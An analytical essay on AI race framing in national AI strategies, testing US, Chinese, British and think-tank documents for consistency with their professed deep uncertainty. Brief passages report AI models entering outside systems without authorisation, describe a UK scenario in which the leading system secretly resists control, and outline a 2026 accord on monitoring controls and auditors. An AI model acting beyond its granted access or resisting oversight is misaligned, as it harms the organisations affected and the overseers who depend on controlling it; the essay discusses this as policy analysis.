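# Race framing in AI strategy documents that profess deep uncertainty

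## What deep uncertainty and race framing mean, and how to test a document for consistency

Governments, think tanks and AI companies publish strategies for artificial intelligence (AI) that cover how fast to build it, what to regulate and where to spend. Many authors write that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how dangerous it will become, and then recommend measures that are useful mainly if countries are racing one another and the authors' own side can win. One example is *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that writes for European policymakers. Its executive summary says that AI's "ultimate trajectory remains radically uncertain". A few paragraphs later, it titles its first group of measures "BUILD capacity for competitiveness".

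A document that professes deep uncertainty and recommends making the economy more competitive may or may not contradict itself. People who do not know which future is coming can still have good reason to pursue competitiveness if it would help in all of them. But if they chose it because they were picturing a race, their recommendation no longer reflects the uncertainty they professed. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to know what kind of uncertainty the document professes and what it assumes when it uses the word "race".

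### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A car insurer deals in ordinary risk. It cannot say which customers will crash next year, but it can estimate from decades of records what share of drivers will claim and how much. Two competent actuaries with the same records would set about the same premium.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers in the United States dropped terrorism cover for commercial property. Congress responded in 2002 with a law to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it would save or cost taxpayers money. Nobody could give reliable odds of another large attack, or say whether a future Congress would bail out uninsured owners.

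*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how analysts at RAND, an American policy research institute, handled the problem. They ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 unknowns. The two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover afterwards. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent doubt about what Congress would do, so they had assumed it would pay nothing and concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money. The RAND team found that almost any other level of compensation would have reversed that conclusion.

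The standard definition of deep uncertainty comes from an earlier RAND study, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model of how things work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes.

All of them cause difficulty in AI strategy. One disagreement about the model is over how quickly AI will improve. Some researchers expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, think diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity are more likely to set the pace.

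The probabilities are no firmer. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave an even chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect this within a decade and that a few think it has already happened. The survey's figure is a probability of a sort, but it is not based on a record of earlier cases, and the experts do not agree on it.

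People also disagree about the value of outcomes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that the greatest single risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), who quote him in *Against racing to AGI*, want policy to avoid catastrophe of any kind, including a takeover by AI itself. More data would settle at most part of this disagreement.

Authors can profess a milder uncertainty. If they write that a race is 80 per cent likely and say what they think is at stake either way, they have described a risk, and they may bet on the likelier outcome without contradicting themselves. The problem arises when authors say that nobody can give the odds and then recommend something that makes sense only at particular odds.

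### The claims inside the word "race"

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line, in which one side's lead is the other's loss. This framing has been common for years. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four ways of presenting AI in the press: as a competition, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as the end of work. CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 and found that competition was the most frequent of the four.

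A strategist who writes that a country must win the AI race makes several claims at once:

- There is a common goal.
- The rivals are pursuing it.
- Being first confers a lasting advantage.
- The winner controls what it built.

The goal of an AI race is hard to name. Countries compete over economic growth, yet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that "there is no GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. Their possible finish line for AI is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country could gain such an advantage in peacetime. The space race had a clear end point in the Moon landing, but they argue that an AI lead would end the competition permanently only if the leader used it to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission.

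Whether the rivals are pursuing the goal depends on their intentions, which outsiders can only infer. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds people across most fields). If they are right, a strategy that presumes a race could help to start one. Arbel and Tokson describe a mechanism in which each side sees the other's extra investment as a threat and invests more in response, and each round adds evidence that the race was real.

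The evidence on lasting advantage is mixed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, and kept quiet about its methods. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader in AI often helps its rivals catch up, because a successful release shows them which approach works. They grant that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machinery have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories, capital and craft knowledge that rivals cannot copy from a published paper. They also grant that AI able to improve itself might turn a small lead into a large one, though they doubt it would improve fast enough. That doubt is probably the weakest point of their case, because people still did most of the research at the time of the o1 episode. Rendall and colleagues think the role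 AI coding agents now play in AI engineering may be an early stage of self-improvement.

Control is the easiest of the claims to overlook, because writers tend to treat it as part of the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. One assumption in that case is that "successfully controlling AGI, while competitors do not" gives a decisive advantage. A country that built AGI first but could not control it would not meet this condition, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence that escaped its makers might itself end up at the top of the international order.

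The full case for racing needs all four of these claims to hold. Suppose someone gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. These figures are invented, and under deep uncertainty nobody has real ones, but the arithmetic shows how several claims can each be likely yet unlikely to all be true. A defender of racing can fairly reply that a one-in-four chance of falling under a rival's domination is enough to act on. That reply is good if racing does little harm in the other three-quarters of cases, but much of the argument about racing is over whether that is so.

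Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, A and B, which makes the view's dependence on these claims easier to see. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and only how the payoffs rank matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back.

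Suppose that leads do not last, or that a lone racer may well lose control of what it builds, so that racing alone is worth less than 3. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, and racing is the best reply only to a rival that races, so the decision depends on what B intends. Suppose also that two racers cut so many corners that both are likely to meet disaster, and that this is worse than losing to a rival. Racing is then a bad reply even to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

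Talk of a race can also do harm where no race exists. In an early academic warning about this, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race. The dangers they named included cutting corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead the world in AI. They also looked for descriptions of the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration.

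Their distinction matters when reading a national strategy, because the officials who write it take part in the events they describe. When they write that their country is in a race, officials in the rival country read it too and may treat it as evidence of what will happen.

### When a competitive recommendation fits the uncertainty

Many measures that make a country more competitive don't depend on a race for their value. A government that hires people who understand AI can regulate better if progress is slow, negotiate better if a treaty is in prospect, and react faster if something goes badly wrong. Lempert and colleagues call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures, and hiring experts arguably fits this definition. CFG defends its competitiveness measures on the same ground, arguing that Europe will need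 the capacity in all five futures it describes, whether AI progress stalls or takes off.

A competitiveness bet is a recommendation whose benefit depends on whether there is a race and whether a lead is worth having. One example is skipping a round of safety tests to release a model three months sooner. If nobody is racing, or if a rival catches up within four months, the country has skipped the tests for almost no benefit.

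A measure's scale can turn it from a hedge, which limits the loss if the main expectation proves wrong, into a bet. A modest programme of domestic chip-making may be a hedge, but a crash programme that takes its money from everything else is a bet. Despite their scepticism, Arbel and Tokson think an American lead in AI is worth having at the margin. They object when politicians use that lead as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets.

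Betting on a race is not always a mistake, because some capacities take years to build and waiting for clarity is also a gamble. A document that openly makes this bet and explains why does not contradict its claim of deep uncertainty.

### The four consistency questions

Four questions test whether a recommendation fits the uncertainty its authors profess:

1. What do the authors say is unknown?
2. Do they test the recommendation in every future they call plausible, including those with no race and those where control of AI fails?
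3. Do they apply doubt evenly, to the rival's aims and the value of a lead as well as to AI's capabilities and risks?
4. Do they say what evidence would change the recommendation?

These questions test consistency, and a consistent document can still be wrong. A document that states with certainty that a race exists and recommends winning it will pass easily, even if its account of the world is completely wrong.

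Whether a document is consistent depends on what it describes as unknown. If it expresses doubt only about when AGI will arrive, all its claims about the race still stand, and a recommendation to race may well follow from them. If it states that nobody knows whether AI will stay under human control, it puts one of those claims in doubt, and it should explain what its plan does if AI does not stay under human control.

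The test here covers only the futures that a document presents as plausible. Lempert and colleagues propose much more, with analysts using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. Each scenario is a possible future used to test a plan, with no claim that it is the likeliest. Few policy papers attempt anything of the kind. The test singles out futures with no race and futures where control fails, because a bet on competitiveness does worst there and because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, many advocates of racing already concede that AGI carries substantial risks. A good result in the headline future is not enough, because, as CFG warns, the same intervention can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another.

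The budget office and the Treasury applied doubt unevenly over terrorism insurance when they assumed a single value for the behaviour of future Congresses, which determined their answer. A paper on AI makes the same error if it discusses at length how little anyone knows about AI's capabilities, then assumes that China is racing and that a lead will last. Critics of racing can make this error too. Arbel and Tokson gave their paper an unqualified title, but in the text they admit there are strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies can build a durable commercial advantage. A critic who called AI's future unknowable but left out that admission would be applying doubt only where it suited the conclusion.

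Authors can answer the question about evidence by naming signposts, which are observable events specified in advance as reasons to change the plan. Lempert and colleagues pursue the same aim by working backward from the decision, asking which assumptions would have to be true for a decision-maker to reject one option and choose another. For a recommendation to race, the signposts might include binding limits that a rival places on its own largest AI projects, a run of years in which followers match every leader within months, or a serious loss of control at a leading laboratory. Authors who name such events show where their uncertainty affects the plan. If no event would change their advice, it does not depend on what they believe about the future of AI.

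## United States government strategy, and whether China is running the same race

American officials have described AI as a race in several public documents, and they grew more confident in that premise between 2021 and 2025. A national commission wrote in March 2021 that the United States had to win, though its members doubted that history was much of a guide. By July 2025 the White House was comparing AI with the space race and offering a "roadmap to victory". In September 2026, after AI models had gained access to outside computer systems without permission, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on safety controls.

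### The 2021 commission

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a 2018 defence bill. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, which included Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon. The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* begins, "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security. The commissioners write that AI is not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon".

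The commissioners of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had no doubts about whether there was a race or who was in it. The Washington Times (2021) quoted their conclusion that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China". On its website, the commission presented the report as "a strategy for winning the AI era" and added that the commissioners had approached the issues with "care and humility".

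The commission recommended a $40 billion investment in AI research, which it called a "modest down payment", with federal spending eventually reaching hundreds of billions, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. It wanted the country "AI-ready by 2025", according to Digital Watch's *US National Security Commission on AI releases final report*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history of the idea, says the commission also asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking machinery. Research money would be useful in most futures. Export controls are closer to a competitiveness bet, because they help only if the rival wants something the controls can deny it and the delay is worth having.

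The commissioners' doubt about precedents weakens their own case for winning. Even sceptics such as Arbel and Tokson accept stealth aircraft as a case of a lasting lead, but if AI is unlike the stealth bomber, that precedent does not help show that a lead in AI would last. If AI is also unlike the space race, no event like the moon landing will mark the end. The commissioners could answer that Congress asked them how to protect the country, and that a security body which waits for a good precedent may act too late. That is a fair reason to prepare for a strong rival, but it does not support the case for winning, because it would apply equally if there were nothing to win.

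### How the premise spread through Washington

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer recounts how companies soon used these fears to their advantage. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on work such as facial recognition would make America fall behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, urged the Pentagon to spend more on it to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

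The commission influenced policy partly through personnel. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes the key work to a small group who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, a commission member who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House.

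After OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, three ideas became popular in these circles: that AGI was imminent ("short timelines"), that it would arrive suddenly ("fast takeoff"), and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Short timelines would leave no time for a treaty, a fast takeoff would make a lead of a few months matter, and a decisive advantage would make that lead permanent. These ideas support the claims that there is a finish line and that crossing it first gives a lasting advantage, but they don't settle whether China is heading for the same line or whether the winner would control what it built. All three are also predictions about how AI will develop, the subject on which strategists most often profess ignorance.

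Donald Trump's advisers still describe a race with China, but they define winning as gaining market share rather than reaching AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". That goal gives officials a reason to sell chips to China, whereas officials who expect AGI soon will want to keep chips out. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, also opposes tight export controls, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants them tighter.

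Companies also used the premise to argue against regulation at home. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates who favour the industry.

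People have cited the race to argue for restricting chip exports and for allowing them, for military budgets and against safety tests. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, described an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If the same premise supports opposite policies, the choice between them must depend on something else.

This history comes from a Transformer article by a critic of the race narrative, who is working on a paper about it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The dates and quotations are easy to check, but companies' influence on officials is harder to establish. Officials who had read China's 2017 plan could have reached the same view without any company's help, and some of the people who pressed the argument on them surely believed it.

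### The 2025 Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" above its title, drops the commission's caution about precedents. It opens by claiming that America is racing for "global dominance" in AI, and two sentences later says that America must win "just like we won the space race". It also states without qualification why winning matters: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economically and militarily.

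The US strategy documents are more hesitant about the technology. In several passages they concede that something is unknown, and most of these passages include a measure to address it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is responsible for many of these measures.

| What the authors say is unknown | What they recommend |
|---|---|
| Why models behave as they do: their inner workings are "poorly understood" | A research programme on explaining and controlling models, and a hackathon to find their weaknesses |
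| Which dangers are coming: the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks" | Government tests of these systems for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks |
| How much AI will change work | A research hub to do scenario planning for "a range of potential AI impact levels" |
| Whether systems in use will fail | AI specialists and procedures in existing plans for responding to emergencies |

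Every measure in the right-hand column would be worth having even without a race. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) particularly praised the government tests of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). One reaction published by the think tank IAPS credits the administration with being aware of both the risks and "the uncertainties surrounding" them.

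The plan's larger measures follow from its opening claim about the race. It calls for federal agencies to revise or repeal rules that needlessly hinder AI, and to limit AI funding to states whose rules might make the money less effective. It would also ease environmental permits for data centres, extend export controls to the components of chip-making machines, and sell allies a full package of American hardware, models and software. Some of this would be useful without a race. The plan makes a good case that slow adoption in places such as hospitals now limits AI's benefits more than any shortage of models, and a country could act on that even if it had no rivals. The case for export controls does depend on having a rival. Deregulation is harder to classify. It may help growth if AI turns out to be manageable, but if one of the "unforeseen risks" mentioned in the introduction appears, the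 government may need the rules it has repealed.

The authors write that the unpredictability of models "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense", but three pages later they recommend that once the Defense Department has automated a task successfully, it should try to "permanently transition" to the AI version as fast as it can. Many of these tasks are office work, and the authors do insist that military AI be secure and reliable. Still, people who cannot predict how a system will behave would normally want to be able to go back.

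The plan does reasonably well on one of the four consistency questions, stating what is unknown, and poorly on the other three. It proposes scenario planning for the job market but does none for the race. It considers no future in which China has a different goal or in which a lead soon disappears. It also doesn't consider AGI or superintelligence, and Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticises this omission.

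The plan's doubt is also uneven. It calls for intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects and for CAISI to assess "the state of international AI competition". This implies that the government does not know these things well, yet the introduction treats them as settled. The plan does contain something like a signpost, in that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should regularly compare how far America and its rivals have adopted AI, and adapt their own programmes to the results. These comparisons could help officials decide whether to speed up or slow down, but they could not show whether a lead was worth having.

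Even so, the White House plan is less inconsistent than many more thoughtful documents, because it professes so little uncertainty. It never says that nobody knows where AI is heading, only that engineers often cannot explain a model's output, which is compatible with confidence about geopolitics. It also describes itself as a set of goals for "near-term execution", and officials who must act within months can reasonably leave long-range forecasting to others. An author who professed deep uncertainty and then recommended the same measures would have much more to explain. The plan's main problem, if it has one, is that its account of the contest may be wrong, and that depends a good deal on China.

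### China's stated aims

The 2017 plan is the best documentary evidence for the race premise. It sets a date for China to become a world leader in AI, which shows that China is competing, but later documents make it less clear what China is competing at. The "AI Plus" initiative, which Transformer calls China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through the country's industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic change. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this commitment may be weaker than it sounds in English.

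China's top economic planning body has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This comparison fits poorly with race framing, because countries gained from electricity by wiring their factories and homes, and the first country to generate it couldn't stop others from doing the same.

In July 2025, days after the American plan appeared, the Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, calling for international cooperation on AI safety and common standards. The plan alone is weak evidence of restraint, since a government can easily call for cooperation while its companies carry on as before. American officials who accept the race premise can also read the Chinese plan as a move in the race, and the White House plan recommends countering Chinese influence in the bodies that set such standards. Samm Sacks, who was in Shanghai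 at the time, heard a Chinese participant complain that the American plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

China's actions are better evidence of its AI strategy than its publications are. A state-led AGI project on the American model would need to concentrate computing power, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do that. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese companies whose leaders do talk about AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese developers "racing along other axes of progress". Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, lists these as efficiency, adoption and physical integration, which includes robotics.

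Open models are another way to compete. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and the American plan says open models could become global standards in parts of business and research. A country could gain a great deal of influence this way without being first to anything.

These contests are not entirely separate from a race to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for AGI research, believes that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. For researchers who agree with him, work on robots is part of developing AGI, so their spending would not look like an American AGI project's even if the goal were the same.

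### The case for discounting stated aims

A defender of the American plan can reply that published strategies prove little. A secret military programme would not appear in AI Plus. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the government could decide to back them. Even Rendall and colleagues wrote only that China does not "yet" appear determined to race.

China's apparent restraint may partly reflect limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. Brookings also mentions industry constraints alongside government policy. If these constraints ease, the restraint may not last. If a chip shortage is keeping China from racing, American export controls may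 be part of the reason, and their supporters could count China's focus on adoption as a success.

Capability matters as well as stated aims, because armed forces that use AI well are dangerous to their opponents even if their government never wanted AGI. On this view, American planners should prepare for what China could do, because its leaders can change their minds faster than the United States can build chip factories or power stations.

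This is a good reply, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the American plan. If nobody can read China's intentions with confidence, its aims are deeply uncertain, and a strategy should allow for China racing, not racing, and changing course. That favours hedges such as protecting laboratories from theft, gathering intelligence and keeping a strong research base over measures that leave the United States worse off if no race develops. The capability argument also weakens the case for focusing on frontier models. If China's strength lies in using AI, an American lead of a few months in the best models would do little to offset it, and the plan's dull proposals for training workers and speeding up adoption may matter more than its talk of dominance.

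### Policy at the end of 2026

American statements in 2026 have continued to emphasize leadership. At a summit in India in February, the American delegation argued for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the American military "the premier AI-enabled fighting force".

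Over the same months, the government began to examine AI models more closely. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the administration kept the framework confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked Trump to publish it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from the administration's new term for AI, followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

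- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor that assesses whether they work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this

Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

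These measures pass the second consistency question more easily than anything in the 2021 report or the 2025 plan. An audit is useful whether or not China is racing, and most useful in futures where control fails. But the measures may not happen. The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks treated the job as done, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The text allows that laws may eventually make sense, but Basu found this reference vague, and to serve as a signpost it would have to specify what event would lead to those laws.

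*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

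US policy has moved both towards and away from cooperation with China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in late September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. Within a week, the president was turning down calls for joint work on safety, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026).

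Trump's language softened a little during the autumn. In early November, Reuters reported him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The incidents of 2026 seem to have changed the administration's view of the technology more than its view of the race. Judging whether a guardrail would let China gain too much ground requires knowing how large the American lead is and how much it matters, but the accord sets no deadline for producing evidence on either.

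## The United Kingdom: official scenarios and a national bet on AI

Britain has too little capital and computing power to build the most powerful AI before the United States or China does, so its strategists need other reasons to invest. In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford, whom ministers had asked for a plan, argued that Britain should bet on AI even though nobody can be sure how far it will advance. Government scientists had already written five scenarios for testing such an argument, and they published five new ones in June 2026.

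### Five futures and no odds

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, published *AI 2030 Scenarios* in 2025. Its officials wrote the scenarios quickly in 2023 for an international AI safety summit that November. They picked five factors that were important and highly uncertain: what AI could do, who would own it and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. They set two extreme outcomes for each factor, which gave 32 combinations. They discarded the implausible ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five: "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints".

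The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) rewrites all five futures and adds a sixth uncertainty, how far AI replaces workers, which officials had previously counted under the uncertainty about use. It presents the scenarios as a way to handle "deep uncertainty" and declines to estimate how likely each future is.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Britain by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, and skilled people still do open-ended work better | Very little extra growth, and many start-ups fail after a market fall in 2028 |
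| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best | Modest growth, less dependence on America, frequent cyberattacks |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, and mostly behaves as intended | An economic boom with stable unemployment |
| Transformation Economy | AI can do the same tasks, but two American companies dominate | Unemployment at recession levels, with profits flowing abroad |
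| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work, and the leading system secretly resists control | Fast growth, mass job losses and little influence abroad |

GO-Science does not favour any of its five scenarios, but all of them contain some form of race. Even at the most cooperative end of its scale for international relations, "Strategic competition and the militarisation of AI persists", although countries agree on common standards. GO-Science mentions global harmony over safety standards only as an example of an unexpected shock. That may be realistic for 2030, but a department that tests a policy in all five scenarios will not learn how the policy would perform without a race.

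Departments can narrow the range of scenarios further. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed highly capable AI when it adapted the scenarios for its own planning, and it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It was reasonable for officials to ask how the health service would cope with advanced AI, but their exercise could not show which plans would waste money if progress slowed.

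### Clifford's asymmetric bet

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is an independent report to ministers by Matt Clifford, with 50 recommendations. He recommends at least twenty times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030, "AI Growth Zones" where data centres get faster planning approval and electricity, tens of thousands more AI professionals, and rapid trials of AI in public services. His most ambitious aim is for Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI to help create "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI.

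Clifford defends the whole programme at the end of his introduction. "No one can say with certainty what AI will look like" in a decade, he writes, and he calls investment "a crucial asymmetric bet - and one the UK can and must make". His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can be certain how AI will develop, though experts on balance expect rapid progress to continue.
2. If progress slows, Britain will still gain a great deal from using today's AI and from its investment in infrastructure and skilled people.
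3. If progress continues, having a stake in advanced AI could decide whether Britain helps to shape science, technology and work or leaves those decisions to others.
4. The risks of investing and preparing too little therefore seem much greater than the risks of doing too much.
5. So Britain should make the bet.

Clifford makes the clearest official case that uncertainty can justify a bet on national competitiveness. He doesn't need to estimate how likely fast progress is, because he expects the investment to pay off whether or not it happens. His argument also requires only that Britain have a stake in AI, not that it come first. An American strategist who wants to win the race has to defend much stronger claims.

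Clifford's reasons for thinking that Britain gains even if AI progress slows do not cover national champions, the riskiest part of the plan. The gains he lists for that case come from using AI, from infrastructure and from talent. His later argument for champions depends on progress continuing at its recent rate, in which case AI should be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by 2029. He admits that the market alone will not pay for a challenger to the leading companies, and he wants the new unit to make "concentrated bets".

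Keir Starmer, then prime minister, sounded more certain than his adviser. In his foreword to the UK government's response, published the same day and also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), he wrote that AI "will turbocharge every mission" of his government.

### How the bet does in each scenario

GO-Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own plans in them. Clifford's plan does worst in Slow Burn, where AI adds very little to growth because of public opposition, unreliable systems, legal liability and organisations that adapt slowly. Yet he is most confident of a safe return in this kind of future, expecting "large benefits" even if progress slows. More data centres would do little to help, because computing power isn't what holds adoption back. A stake in a start-up bought before the scenario's 2028 market fall might be worth nothing.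 Clifford could fairly reply that a government which trained workers and brought AI into hospitals might get more out of it than the scenario assumes. That supports the spending on skills and public services, but does little to justify the supercomputers or the national champions.

In Open Frontier, countries that use AI fare better than companies that build it. Businesses can adapt good models at minimal cost, while the leading developers lose value. Britain would gain from having trained its workers and would badly need cyber defences, but a company it had backed to build frontier models would face fierce competition on price.

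The plan best fits the Augmented Growth scenario. In this scenario, a shortage of computing power forces organisations to ration their use of AI, and GO-Science thinks Britain could stay close to the technological frontier if it keeps investing in skills, infrastructure and research.

The Transformation Economy scenario contains both the best evidence for the bet and the biggest obstacle to it. In it, profits leave the country because Britain is weak in frontier AI and computing, and high energy prices and planning rules push its companies towards data centres elsewhere in Europe. Growth Zones address that problem. A national champion would be very valuable in this scenario, but only two companies, both American, have the capital and computing power to train the leading systems. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, a small fraction of what Microsoft alone has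 put into OpenAI.

In Take-Off, Washington controls the leading systems and gives close intelligence allies such as Britain limited access months later. GO-Science describes the middle powers as "unable to compete", and a stake of the size Britain can afford seems unlikely to change that.

Spending on skills and on the use of AI is therefore worthwhile in most of these futures, and spending on data centres is worthwhile if progress continues. Backing a frontier champion is worthwhile only if progress continues and the market still has room for a newcomer. In its 2023 work, GO-Science listed "low regret" areas where action looked worthwhile across its scenarios: tackling bias, teaching people to use AI safely, and strengthening international collaboration. Of these, only skills has a large place in Clifford's plan.

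### What the money displaces

In the passage about the bet, Clifford compares investing only with not investing, and not with other uses of the money, though he notes elsewhere that Britain has "a tight fiscal situation". The government has since committed £2 billion to computing capacity and £240 million to the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which tests frontier models. The gap does not show that computing took money from the institute, because supercomputers cost more than researchers and Clifford wanted the institute to grow.

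Looser regulation may be a bigger drawback of the bet than the spending. Clifford recommends that every regulator publish a yearly report on how it has enabled innovation and growth. If that doesn't change their behaviour, he suggests a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could override a sector's rules to license trials of AI products. Such a body might do little harm if AI turns out to be easy to manage, but it could slow Britain's response if AI is hard to manage.

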